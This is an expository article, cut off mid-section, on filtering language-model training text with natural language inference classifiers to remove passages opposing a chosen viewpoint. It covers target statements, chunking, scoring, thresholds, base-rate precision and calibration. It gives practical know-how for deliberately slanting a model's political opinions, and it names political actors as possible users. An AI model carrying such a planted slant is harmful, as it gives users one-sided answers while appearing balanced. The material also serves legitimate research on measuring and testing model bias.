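# Filtering training text with natural language inference models, and its effect on a language model's slant

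## What the method is and the terms it uses

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text implies another (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). An NLI model is a classifier that assigns one of these three labels to a pair of texts. Researchers built such models mainly to test how well machines handle meaning, but developers can also use them to screen the training text for a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The developer writes a viewpoint as a sentence, uses the NLI model to compare each candidate passage with it, and drops the passages labelled as contradictions. The aim is for a language model trained on the remaining text to lean towards the viewpoint.

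Suppose the viewpoint is "The minimum wage should be raised". These are three passages that might turn up in a collection of web text, with the label that each ought to get:

| Passage | Correct label |
|---|---|
| "Congress ought to lift the minimum wage this year. Nobody can rent a flat on what it pays now." | entailment |
| "The minimum wage is high enough already, and lawmakers should leave it alone." | contradiction |
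| "Congress set the first federal minimum wage in 1938, at 25 cents an hour." | neutral |

The passage is the premise, the text taken as given. The sentence judged against it is the hypothesis, and in this method the hypothesis is always the target statement, the sentence that expresses the viewpoint the trained model is meant to hold. A contradiction filter would drop the second passage and keep the other two. (In practice an NLI model gives each label a score, and the filter acts when the contradiction score passes a chosen threshold.)

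### What the labels mean and where models learn them

The definitions come from the datasets. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, asked writers for one hypothesis that is necessarily true or appropriate whenever the premise is true, one that is necessarily false or inappropriate, and one where neither condition applies. The words "or appropriate" matter because it is hard to call a sentence containing "should" true or false. Burnham (2023), in *Stance Detection*, adopts a looser test from earlier work on entailment, in which a text entails a hypothesis when a human reader would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true.

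Contradiction is harder to define, because it depends on whether the two texts are about the same thing. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, pointed out that if annotators never assume a shared event, almost the only contradictions are between broad universal claims. If they always assume one, even unrelated sentences contradict each other, such as one about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court and one about somebody's lunch. They avoided both problems by tying the two sentences of every pair to the same photograph. Web passages have no such photograph. "Seattle should hold its minimum wage where it is" contradicts the target statement only if that statement covers Seattle,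 and the pair doesn't show whether it does.

The Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) holds 570,152 sentence pairs based on photo captions. About 2,500 online workers read captions without seeing the photos and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". Bowman and colleagues then had four more people label about a tenth of the pairs, bringing the total to five labels per pair. At least three of the five labels matched in 98% of cases, and all five matched in 58%. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and only 0.60 for neutral.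 The lower agreement on neutral pairs matters because most passages in a large corpus are neutral towards any particular target statement.

The captions in SNLI describe visible scenes, so they rarely express beliefs or obligations. Williams and colleagues noted that words such as "should" were too rare in SNLI to affect a model's results. This is a problem for the filtering method because most of its target statements express beliefs or obligations. Their corpus, MultiNLI, has about 433,000 pairs, 392,702 of them for training. Its premises come from ten kinds of English, including government documents, magazine articles, telephone calls and fiction, so they are much closer to the text a filter would process. They are still short, averaging 22 words, while a training passage may run to several paragraphs.

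What a model learns from one of these datasets transfers only partly to the other. One neural network that Williams and colleagues tested scored 86.7% on the SNLI captions when trained on SNLI, and 60.7% when trained on MultiNLI. Models have improved a great deal since, but Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, still finds them less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of pairs than on familiar ones, where their accuracy is near the human level.

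### Why one NLI model can serve for any target statement

An ordinary text classifier learns a fixed list of categories from labelled examples. To find opposition to a higher minimum wage, a user would have to label a thousand or more passages on that subject, and then start again for rent control. An NLI model lets the user write any sentence as the hypothesis. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model has had no training examples of the categories.

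Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, developed the idea for general use. They turned each category into a hypothesis ("this text is about sports", "this text expresses anger") and classified texts with BERT, a Google language model they had trained on existing entailment datasets. With no examples from the new tasks, their combined system picked the right one of ten topics for 45.7% of texts, compared with 10% for always giving the same answer. It did less well on emotions. Accuracy also depended heavily on the wording of the hypothesis, falling from 48.4% to 26.0% on topics when a dictionary definition replaced the topic's name. Among the categories for disaster reports, results were good for "water" and "shelter" but poor for "regime change". The researchers thought "regime change" was too abstract, and political target statements also tend to be abstract.

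Yin and colleagues needed to know only whether a category applied, so they merged the neutral and contradiction labels into one, "non-entailment". Their experiments are good evidence that an NLI model can handle a hypothesis from outside its training data, but they don't show whether it can distinguish a passage that opposes the hypothesis from one that is unrelated to it. A contradiction filter depends on that distinction, because dropping every passage that doesn't entail the target statement would remove nearly the whole corpus.

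NLI models are also small enough to run on an ordinary processor or a single graphics card, while asking a large generative model about each passage takes far more computing. Burnham recommends trying NLI models first on large collections of political text. Their drawback is that they rely on the plain content of the passage. The phrase "come and take it" signals support for gun ownership among American conservatives, but nobody could infer that from the words alone.

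### Stance and contradiction

The developer wants to remove opposition, which is a type of stance. Stance is the position a text takes towards a statement, which can be for, against or neither. Stance always has a target, and Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Perspectives*, use this to distinguish it from ideology, a stable system of ideas that shows across many subjects. The text need not name the target, according to the definition in *A Survey on Stance Detection for Mis- and Disinformation Identification* (2021). Stance also differs from tone. Burnham gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which has a cheerful tone but a negative stance towards Trump.

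*Improving Stance Detection by Leveraging Measurement Knowledge from Social Sciences* (2022) explicitly converts NLI labels into stance labels. It rewrites the target as a sentence such as "I am in favour of traditional gender role division", then treats entailment as "in favour", contradiction as "against" and neutral as neutral. This works for passages that state their position outright, like those in the table above, but it can fail for passages that only give an argument. An opponent of a minimum wage rise might write "Some teenagers lose their first jobs when the minimum wage goes up", but a person could accept that and still support the rise, so the passage counts against the target statement without contradicting it.

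Cabrio and Villata (2014), in *Towards a Benchmark of Natural Language Arguments*, counted how often this happens. They took 320 pairs of arguments from Debatepedia, an online encyclopedia of debates. In each pair, one argument supported or attacked the other, and a trained linguist marked which pairs were also entailments or contradictions. Of the 180 supporting pairs, 111 were entailments. Of the 140 attacks, 100 were contradictions. One of the other 40 paired "Coca chewing is bad for human health" with "Chewing coca offers an energy boost", which can both be true.

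If opposing passages in a training corpus resembled those debate arguments, a filter that detected strict contradiction perfectly would still leave 29 of every 100 in the corpus. The proportion in real web text could well be different. Debatepedia contributors answered one another point by point, which probably makes flat contradiction more common there than in a newspaper report on job losses. The sample is also small, and even two linguists did not always agree on what counted as strict contradiction (their agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

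NLI models do not always follow strict logic, and some will label the passage about teenagers a contradiction. That label is wrong under the dataset definition but useful for the filter, because the passage opposes the target statement. The error that matters for this method therefore depends on stance. A false contradiction is a contradiction label on a passage that does not oppose the target statement. If the model had labelled the sentence about 1938 a contradiction, the filter would have removed a historical statement that does not oppose the target.

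### Slant

Stance belongs to a single text and a single target. Slant, which the developer hopes to produce in the trained model, is broader. It is a consistent lean in the opinions, emphasis or framing of a model's answers. The word comes from research on news, and *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (2021) traces it to Robert Entman's work on how the framing of reports favours one side over the other. The survey also describes a well-known index by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, who scored 433 newspapers by how often they used phrases typical of one party in Congress, such as "death tax" for Republicans and "estate tax" for Democrats. A newspaper could get a high score without printing any opinion about taxation.

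Language models can be slanted in the same subtle way. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes one form of bias in which a model states political opinions as its own, and another, asymmetric coverage, in which it stresses one legitimate view and omits others even though the user didn't ask for one side. The facts in a one-sided answer may all be correct. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) gives the example of Grok 4's answer on whether to abolish capital punishment, which raised arguments on both sides but dismissed those for abolition.

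This breadth means that the filter can miss some framing and can also create it. An article that says "death tax" throughout but never argues about the tax is neutral towards a statement such as "The estate tax should stay", so it passes the filter with its slant intact. Daffara and colleagues list selection, the choice of what to present and what to leave out, first among the ways framing works, ahead of emphasis. A filter that removes one side's arguments makes that choice for the whole corpus, so the collection can be slanted even if no single remaining passage is.

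### Who would use it, and what has to be true for it to work

Developers train a language model in stages, and they can filter the text at any of them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a huge general corpus. Continued pretraining does the same with more plain text, often from one field; Burnham mentions a model adapted to political posts on Twitter. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a small, chosen dataset, often questions with answers. Wankmüller (2021) explains in *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* that a pretrained model needs far fewer examples to learn a new task than one that starts from nothing. The later stages are therefore open to people who could never afford pretraining.

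Some of those people would be developers who want a model to hold values they have published. They could turn each value that takes a side into a target statement. No single target statement expresses OpenAI's published standard for ChatGPT on political questions, which is objectivity by default. Researchers could use the method to make models with a known lean, which they need for trying out tests for slant. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, fine-tuned two families of models while developing such a test.

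Governments, parties and owners with a political aim may also want to filter training text. In July 2025 a US executive order set out to keep "woke" AI out of government use, but Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that it was unclear how companies could comply. The essay *AI's Political Architecture*, by a co-author of the political scientists Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, notes that for now technology executives decide the ideological direction of their models. An inexpensive filter would help bring about either of the two futures the essay sketches, a healthy competition between models with different informed views or a media system under the control of billionaires.

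The method relies on a chain of four claims. There seems to be no published study that tests the whole chain, from a ready-made NLI model through training to a measured slant, so the evidence has to come from work on the individual claims.

1. **The classifier recognises opposition.** The NLI model must give high contradiction scores to passages that oppose the target statement and low ones to the rest, in text much longer and messier than photo captions.
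2. **The filter changes the corpus.** Enough opposing text must go, and little enough of everything else, for the balance of views in the remainder to shift. A good classifier does not guarantee this. If only a few passages in ten thousand oppose the statement, dropping them barely alters the mix, and even a low error rate on the others could remove more neutral text than opposing text.
3. **The changed corpus changes the model.** A language model may already have met the opposing arguments in earlier training, or pick the same views up from passages on other subjects that no one thought to screen.
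4. **The change shows in use.** A lean that appears when the model fills in a questionnaire may vanish when somebody asks it for help with an essay on wages, and the second case is the one most users would meet.

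## How a contradiction filter works and how its threshold is set

A contradiction filter takes a collection of documents and one or more target statements and returns a smaller collection. The developer writes the statements, picks out passages on the same subject and cuts long documents into chunks. The NLI model scores each chunk against each statement. A program then combines those scores into one score per document and compares that score with the threshold.

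### Writing the target statements

NLI models work best with short hypotheses that make a single claim. *Political DEBATE* (Burnham, Kahn and colleagues, 2024) trains two NLI models on political text and recommends templates such as "The author of this text supports (politician or policy position)". A viewpoint with several parts needs several hypotheses. To find tweets that played down COVID-19, Burnham wrote separate hypotheses on subjects such as masks and vaccines, used keywords to match them to tweets, and counted a tweet if it entailed any hypothesis that played the disease down.

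Adding statements to the filter catches more opposing text, but it also flags more irrelevant text. In *Detecting Statements in Text*, Chausson and Ross (2024) used an NLI model to find claims such as "Sea levels are not rising" in extracts from newspapers and social media. They started with 31 statements and added ten to cover extracts the model had missed. Recall, the share of relevant extracts that the system found, rose from 67% to 77%. Precision, the share of flagged extracts that were relevant, fell from 71% to 59%.

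Small changes in wording had little effect when Burnham classified the same texts with nine differently worded hypotheses about support for Donald Trump. The scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.66, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Complicated wording is riskier. Chausson and Ross suspected that the two negatives and nested clauses in one of their statements, "The weather being cold is not proof that global warming is not happening", confused the model.

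### Selecting passages on the subject

Most of a web corpus has nothing to do with the minimum wage. Scoring unrelated text, such as recipes, against the target statement wastes computing time and can produce false contradictions. A keyword search is the simplest way to exclude this text, and it also selects passages that are easier to judge. In Burnham's data, human coders disagreed about 19.5% of the documents that mentioned Trump by name and 34.0% of those that did not.

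Another option is a retrieval model, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. *FACTTRACK* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) looked for contradictions between facts in story outlines and passed a pair of facts to its NLI model only if the pair's similarity score was above 0.5.

The NLI model can also do the topic search, using a hypothesis such as "This text is about the minimum wage". *NEWSCLAIMS* (Gangi Reddy, Chinthakindi and colleagues, 2021) tested this approach on 143 news articles about COVID-19, with discouraging results. It started with a program that finds factual claims on any subject, then added an NLI model to pick out the claims on four chosen topics. Precision rose from 13.0% to 21.8%, but recall fell from 86.5% to 53.3%. The model confused neighbouring topics and labelled most claims about cures as claims about protection from the virus. A contradiction filter never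 scores the opposing passages that its topic search misses. Those passages stay in the corpus, so the filter's recall can't be higher than that of the topic search.

### Splitting long documents

Many NLI models read at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), or a little under 400 English words, and the software usually cuts off the rest. In *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that accuracy held up well as premises grew, then dropped sharply near that limit. For longer premises, they split the text into sentences and scored each one separately. This raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.21 to 0.41 out of 1.

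Splitting can help with shorter documents too, because a model can miss a local conflict when the premise is long. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a news summary whose last sentence had no support in the article. The model gave an entailment score of 0.91 when it compared the whole summary with the whole article, but when it compared them sentence by sentence, the unsupported sentence scored at most 0.04 against any sentence of the article.

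Small chunks can cause errors because they lose context. If a chunk begins "It should stay where it is", nothing in that sentence shows whether "it" is the minimum wage or a bus stop. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes this problem in HallDetect, a system that checks AI-written text against its source. Pronouns separated from the nouns they referred to produced spurious contradictions. One remedy is to let chunks overlap. The method in *AI-based Question Answering Assistance for Analyzing Natural-language Requirements* (2023) keeps each paragraph whole if it fits within 512 tokens. Otherwise, it fills a chunk with as many whole sentences as fit and starts the next chunk with the last sentence of the one before. HallDetect uses a different remedy that takes more computation. It splits every document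 five times, into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 chunks, which makes up to 31 chunks to score.

Burnham recommends using single sentences unless the documents have natural divisions, citing an earlier comparison in which single sentences and segments of about five sentences performed about equally well. But his purpose was to measure opinion. Deleting individual sentences from training text leaves gaps, so a developer may do better to score sentences but delete whole paragraphs or documents.

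### Scoring a pair

For each pair of chunk and statement, the NLI model produces three raw numbers, one per label, which can be positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. If the raw numbers for entailment, neutral and contradiction are e, n and c, then

contradiction score = exp(c) / (exp(e) + exp(n) + exp(c))

and the other two scores have exp(e) or exp(n) on top instead. Suppose the model gives "The minimum wage is high enough already" the raw numbers e = −2, n = 1 and c = 2. The scores are then 0.01 for entailment, 0.27 for neutral and 0.72 for contradiction.

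Schuster and colleagues warn that the scores are not calibrated, especially on text unlike the training data, so a score of 0.72 does not mean there is a 72% chance that the passage contradicts the statement. The share of real contradictions among passages that score 0.72 could be 30% or 95%, and the only way to find out is to check against human labels.

Mixing up the order of a model's labels can ruin a filter without causing an error message. Laurer's sample code for *DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli*, a popular NLI model, lists entailment first and contradiction last. The code for Hugging Face's *nli-deberta-v3-large*, which has a very similar name, lists contradiction first, then entailment, then neutral. A developer who wrote a filter for the second model and switched to the first without updating the label order would drop the passages that support the target statement instead of those that contradict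 it.

The contradiction score also depends on whether the neutral label is included. The sample code for Facebook's *bart-large-mnli*, another widely used model, discards the neutral score and applies softmax to entailment and contradiction alone. That works for sorting texts by topic, but it can give a neutral sentence a high contradiction score. Suppose the sentence about Congress setting the first federal minimum wage in 1938 has raw scores of e = −2, n = 4 and c = 0. Its contradiction score is 0.02 with all three labels but 0.88 without the neutral label, and the filter would almost certainly drop it. Political DEBATE can't produce a contradiction score because Burnham and colleagues trained it with only two labels, merging neutral and contradiction into "not entail".

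It also matters which text is the premise. Entailment can hold in only one direction: "Congress should raise the minimum wage to $20" entails "The minimum wage should be raised", but not the reverse, because the second sentence gives no figure. Contradiction should hold in both directions, so *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?* (2018) proposed swapping the texts to test whether a model had really learned the relation. Models have often failed this test. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) found that when a model based on BERT labelled a pair a contradiction, it gave the swapped pair a different label about 60% of the time. Newer and much larger models do better but are still sometimes inconsistent. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) found 49 one-way contradictions among 495 pairs of mathematical sentences labelled by large language models.

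The passage should be the premise, because the models are trained on pairs in which the premise tends to be longer. In MultiNLI the average premise is about twice as long as the average hypothesis, and Schuster and colleagues found that accuracy falls when the hypothesis is long. A cautious developer could score each pair in both orders and drop a passage only if both scores are high, though this doubles the computation.

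### Combining scores over chunks and statements

A document of twenty sentences has twenty contradiction scores for each target statement. The filter usually takes the highest or the average.

Averaging the sentence scores hides a single contradicting sentence. If one sentence scores 0.95 and the other nineteen score 0.02, the average is under 0.07. Taking the maximum keeps the 0.95, but it also means that one wrongly high score can get the whole document flagged. If the model wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless sentences and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 9.5% of harmless twenty-sentence documents. At an error rate of 5% per sentence, it will flag 64% of them. Taking the maximum over ten target statements likewise gives every passage ten chances to be flagged by mistake. A threshold that works well for single sentences is therefore too low for the maximum over a long document.

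Laban and colleagues first combined the two, taking the maximum score over the article's sentences for each summary sentence and then averaging these maximums over the summary. They found the maximum too sensitive to outliers, so their improved version sorts all the scores into 50 bands and learns from examples how much weight to give each band.

HallDetect finds the chunk that most strongly entails a claim and the chunk that most strongly contradicts it, then subtracts the second score from the first. Neutral text scores near zero because both numbers are low. One confident contradiction is enough to flag a whole response. On a test with news summaries, this method caught 96% to 100% of the unfaithful ones, but only 58% to 64% of those it flagged were unfaithful. The same NLI model, applied to whole documents, caught 52% of the unfaithful summaries, and 83% of those it flagged were unfaithful.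 Oukelmoun and colleagues accept the false alarms because their system is meant for audits, where a person can check whatever it flags, but nobody will check most of the passages that a training filter drops.

Running the model a second time on selected sentences can also help. Schuster and colleagues scored every sentence of a set of contracts, then combined the five most entailing and five most contradicting sentences and ran the model on that text. The F1 score for contradiction rose from 0.26 to 0.40. The added context can show, for example, that an apparently contradicting sentence states a view the document later rejects.

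### Three rules for dropping or keeping

The most direct rule is to drop any passage whose contradiction score exceeds the threshold. Neutral passages should have low contradiction scores, so they stay, and the corpus keeps most of its size and variety. The weakness is that the rule also keeps opposing arguments that don't contradict the target statement, like the one about teenagers losing their first jobs.

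A stricter rule keeps a passage only if its entailment score is high enough. *WikiSplit++* (2024) used a version of this rule to clean training data for models that break a complex sentence into simple ones. It removed an example unless every simple sentence scored higher for entailment than for neutral or contradiction. This suits the task because a simple sentence should add nothing to the complex one, so even a neutral result is a fault. But if 3% of a million web passages support a higher minimum wage, even a perfect classifier would keep only 30,000 under this rule, which is far too few for pretraining but could be plenty for fine-tuning. The rule would also remove the argument about teenagers, which doesn't entail the target statement.

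The last option is to compare the entailment scores of the target statement and its negation, "The minimum wage should not be raised", and ignore the contradiction score. Gangi Reddy and colleagues did this to decide whether the source of a claim was affirming or refuting something about COVID-19. Their method was right for 87.5% of claims, compared with 70.3% for always answering "affirm" and 94.9% for people. Its F1 score for refutations was 0.79.

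However, every claim in that test took a side, so the model was never tested on neutral ones. For the sentence about 1938, the entailment scores might be 0.02 for the target statement and 0.03 for its negation, and a plain comparison would drop the sentence. The filter should therefore drop a passage only if the negation's score is higher than the target statement's and also exceeds a threshold.

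The negation also has to be specific. NewsClaims used hypotheses of the form "This refutes the origin of the virus", and the model misclassified a sentence in which an Oxford professor doubted that the virus came from China. The researchers thought "China is not the origin of the virus" would have worked better. When Chausson and Ross added a comparison with negated statements to their thresholds, precision rose by only two percentage points and recall fell by one. The extra scoring may therefore help little when thresholds are already well chosen.

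| Rule | Neutral passages | Scores needed per chunk and statement |
|---|---|---|
| Drop if contradiction is above a threshold | Mostly kept | One |
| Keep only if entailment is above a threshold | Mostly dropped | One |
| Drop if the negation has the higher entailment score | Close to a coin toss, unless there is also a minimum score | Two |

The third rule works with two-label models such as Political DEBATE. The first rule is the natural choice for a developer who wants to change the balance of views in a large corpus and leave the rest alone. The calculations below assume the first rule.

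### Why a low base rate makes precision hard

A filter's usefulness depends heavily on how common opposing text is. Let π be the base rate, the share of passages that really oppose the target statement. Let r be the recall, the share of those passages that the filter drops. Let f be the false-positive rate, the share of other passages that it drops.

Out of N passages, πN oppose the statement and the filter drops πrN of them. The other (1 − π)N do not oppose it, and the filter drops (1 − π)fN of those. Precision is the first group of dropped passages divided by both groups together, and N cancels out:

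precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000,000 passages, 30,000 (3%) oppose the target statement. The developer can choose between a low threshold, with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and a high threshold, with 50% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing passages dropped | 24,000 | 15,000 |
| Other passages dropped | 48,500 | 4,850 |
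| Total dropped | 72,500 | 19,850 |
| Precision | 33% | 76% |
| Opposing share of what remains | 0.65% | 1.5% |

With the low threshold, two out of three dropped passages don't oppose the statement, even though the filter correctly keeps 95% of such passages. They are so common that the remaining 5% outnumber all the opposing passages. The high threshold wrongly drops a tenth as many passages, but it only halves the opposing share, from 3% to 1.5%.

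Which is better depends on what the developer is willing to lose. The 48,500 passages wrongly removed out of a million are unlikely to be spread evenly across subjects, because a sentence about wage laws is easier to confuse with opposition to a minimum wage rise than a recipe is. If 70,000 of the million passages discuss the minimum wage without opposing a rise, and all the mistakes fall among them, the filter would remove 69% of the neutral and supportive writing on the subject the developer cares about.

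Precision is much lower when fewer passages oppose the statement. If only 0.1% do, the filter at the high threshold removes 500 of them along with 4,995 other passages, and precision falls from 76% to 9%.

This is the main argument for selecting passages by topic first. If a keyword search picked out 100,000 passages, including 27,000 of the 30,000 opposing ones, the base rate would be 27%. The low threshold would then drop 21,600 opposing passages and 3,650 others, a precision of 86%. The real gain would be smaller, since the false-positive rate is probably higher among passages on the subject than in the corpus as a whole. The filter also can't remove the 3,000 opposing passages that the search missed.

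### What studies found about thresholds

The best threshold can vary widely between statements, so the 0.5 that many developers would start with may not suit all of them. To test that starting point, Chausson and Ross used Facebook's model and set a separate threshold for each statement, using a small number of human labels. The best thresholds ranged from 0.34 to 0.99 for statements about climate change, and from 0.03 to 0.99 for statements about the topic or stance of tweets on subjects such as abortion and feminism.

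The separate thresholds raised the F1 score on climate claims from 0.09 to 0.68. On symptoms of depression in Reddit posts it rose from 0.07 to 0.35, and on the tweets only from 0.47 to 0.54. So a threshold of 0.5 can be nearly useless or almost good enough, and the developer can't tell which without labeled examples. The tests used entailment scores from a single model and didn't measure contradiction scores, but there is no obvious reason why a threshold of 0.5 would work better for those.

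To find a threshold with few labels, Chausson and Ross used a method called probabilistic bisection, which resembles the game of guessing a number by halving the range:

1. At the start, every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely to be the best.
2. The program finds the middle of that distribution and shows a person the text whose score is closest to it.
3. If the person says that the text doesn't make the claim, the best threshold is probably higher, so the program shifts weight upwards. If the text does make the claim, the program shifts weight downwards.
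4. The program repeats this until most of the weight lies in a narrow range, or until it runs out of texts with suitable scores.

The program sets the probability that each answer points in the right direction at 70%, so one odd text doesn't throw the threshold off for long. When the researchers raised this to 90%, the threshold fluctuated and moved away from the best value. The method needed 12 to 21 labels per statement on average. The climate task took 457 labels in total, and the method outperformed a classifier trained on 23,436 labelled examples, which had an F1 score of 0.62.

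The thresholds were not very stable. When Chausson and Ross divided the climate data into three parts and repeated the process on each, the highest and lowest thresholds for the same statement differed by 0.13 on average and by as much as 0.28. The average difference was 0.07 for statements where the process finished on all three parts, but most of the climate statements ran out of suitable texts before it finished.

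In FactTrack, Lyu and colleagues estimated that 2.98% of their 856,748 pairs of facts from story outlines were contradictions, almost exactly the base rate in the invented example. They fine-tuned an NLI model on about 18,700 of these pairs, which GPT-4 had labelled. They then ranked a separate test set by contradiction score and checked samples from different parts of the ranking. They flagged the top 3%, which meant a threshold of 0.2359, and found that precision and recall were both 60%.

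The two figures match when a filter flags as many pairs as there are real contradictions, because the number of wrongly flagged pairs then equals the number of missed contradictions. The formula above also gives a false-positive rate of about 1.2%, which the paper doesn't report. In the invented corpus, a filter this accurate would drop 30,000 passages, 18,000 of them opposing, and cut the opposing share from 3% to about 1.2%.

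A ready-made model would probably do worse than that on political web text. Lyu and colleagues had adapted their model to story outlines, their facts were single short statements, and GPT-4 produced both the training labels and the test labels. Their low threshold doesn't necessarily suit other models either. FactTrack itself uses a second threshold, 0.8, for the step that updates which facts are currently true, because a missed contradiction does less harm there.

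### Calibrating on a hand-labelled sample

To choose a threshold well, the developer needs estimates of recall and the false-positive rate at several values. The estimates have to come from people who read passages and decide whether each one opposes the target statement. These readers should judge stance rather than strict contradiction, and they should not see the model's scores.

A simple random sample is inefficient because, at a base rate of 3%, a thousand passages contain only about thirty opposing ones. Lyu and colleagues instead sampled heavily from the passages with the highest scores. A developer can do the same by sorting the corpus into bands by contradiction score, labelling some passages from each band, and scaling each band's results up to its full size. The table shows how this might look for the invented corpus.

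| Contradiction score | Passages in band | Labelled | Found to oppose | Estimated opposing passages in band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 20,000 | 200 | 150 | 15,000 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 50,000 | 200 | 36 | 9,000 |
| Below 0.5 | 930,000 | 600 | 4 | 6,200 |

The estimated total is 30,200 opposing passages. A threshold of 0.9 would drop 20,000 passages, with 75% precision and about 50% recall. A threshold of 0.5 would drop 70,000, with 34% precision and about 79% recall. These results are close to those for the high and low thresholds in the earlier example, and the developer estimated them by labelling 1,000 of the million passages.

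The precision estimate is fairly solid because it rests on hundreds of labels from the bands that the filter would drop. Recall is much less certain because it depends on the number of opposing passages in the huge bottom band, where the sample contained only four. Given sampling error, that band could contain anywhere from about 1,700 to 15,800 of them, so recall at the threshold of 0.5 could be between 60% and 93%. A developer who needs to know how much opposition remains should label mostly passages that score below the threshold.

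A large language model can provide extra labels. Burnham and colleagues checked 400 labels that GPT-4o had given to political documents. They agreed with 92.5%, judged 3.5% plainly wrong, and considered the remaining 4% open to interpretation. This accuracy is good enough for the upper bands. In the bottom band, where fewer than 1% of passages oppose the statement, a 3.5% error rate could mean that more passages are wrongly labeled as opposing it than actually oppose it.

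After choosing a threshold, the developer should test it on newly labelled passages, because a threshold tuned to one sample will look slightly better on that sample than on others. Burnham estimates that a few hours of labelling is often enough to measure performance to within five or ten percentage points. He also suggests repeating the classification with reworded hypotheses and with a different model. Each target statement needs its own check because thresholds vary so much between statements.

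Temperature scaling instead adjusts the scores themselves, by dividing the three raw numbers by a constant before applying softmax. The developer chooses the constant that makes the scores match the labels best. With a constant of 2, the score of 0.72 in the earlier example becomes 0.57. This can make scores easier to interpret, but a filter only needs a good cut-off. In Chausson and Ross's tests, separate thresholds gave better results than temperature scaling on all three tasks.

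Labels can also improve the model. Burnham and colleagues fine-tuned the larger Political DEBATE model to recognise tweets that played down COVID-19, using random samples of labelled tweets. With 25 labelled tweets, it slightly outperformed an earlier classifier trained on about 2,000. But fine-tuning changes the scores, so the developer would have to set the threshold again, using labels that were not part of the fine-tuning.

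### The cost compared with a large-model judge

A developer could use a large language model instead of an NLI model and ask it whether each passage opposes the target statement. This would probably be more accurate. On 2,135 short political texts, Burnham found that GPT-4 correctly identified support for Trump in 89% of cases, and the best NLI model did so in 83%. Large models can also take a long instruction that explains what counts as opposition, while an NLI model gets one short sentence.

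The NLI model was far cheaper to run. It processed the whole set in 13.5 seconds on a graphics card, or about 17 minutes on an ordinary processor. At the graphics card's speed, a million short texts would take less than two hours. In 2023, Burnham estimated that classifying a million tweets with GPT-4 would cost $6,260. Prices for a given level of ability have fallen steeply since, so the cost difference is now much smaller. Smaller open models avoid the fee but still take longer than the NLI model. One with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) needed nearly two and a half minutes for the original set and was less accurate.

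The NLI model's speed advantage over a large model shrinks when documents are long. Scoring a million documents of twenty sentences each against five target statements takes 100 million separate comparisons, or about a week on one graphics card at the speed Burnham measured. A large model can read each document once and consider all five statements together. Oukelmoun and colleagues' system may run the NLI model 31 times for each claim, and they say it is an open question whether this is still faster than one call to a large model.

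A developer can also use the NLI model with a low threshold to find suspicious passages, then use a large model to decide which of them to drop. In the invented example, the low threshold flags 72,500 passages. Sending only those to the large model would cost about $450 at Burnham's 2023 price, and the large model could restore many of the 48,500 passages that the NLI model flagged by mistake. It could not catch the 6,000 opposing passages that the NLI model missed.

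## Tests of NLI models on opinionated text: where false contradictions come from

NLI models label about nine in ten pairs correctly on general benchmarks. On political and argumentative text, their results range from very poor to better than some large language models. Much depends on whether the model was trained on similar text, so a developer who filters with a ready-made model should expect results near the poor end.

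### Ready-made models

Facebook's BART-large model, trained on MultiNLI, did badly in a direct test. For *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) collected 88,110 answers from 11 language models to 89 political statements. They needed to classify each answer as agreeing with the statement, disagreeing with it, neutral or unrelated. Two of the researchers labelled 264 answers by hand to check the NLI model, and its labels were too inaccurate to use. They then fine-tuned it on 1,320 other answers that one of them had labelled. This roughly doubled its F1 score, to 0.93, so the original model must have scored about 0.47.

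The 0.93 covers only answers that the fine-tuned model labelled with at least 0.9 confidence. The researchers discarded the rest, about a third of the data. A filter could similarly leave uncertain passages in the corpus. The remaining mistakes tended towards false disagreement. The model found 97% of the answers that disagreed, but 14% of the answers it labelled as disagreement were something else, a higher share than for any other label. That is only about six answers, so this pattern could be due to chance.

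*Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) gives a better idea of how many false contradictions a ready-made model can produce. Brackin looked for companies that promise one thing about personal data and describe another practice elsewhere in the same privacy policy. Language models broke the policies into short statements, and a program paired promises with practices and removed pairs that were too different in meaning. A ready-made DeBERTa model then flagged every pair with a contradiction score of at least 0.5. Three large language models judged the flagged pairs that were closest in meaning, by majority vote.

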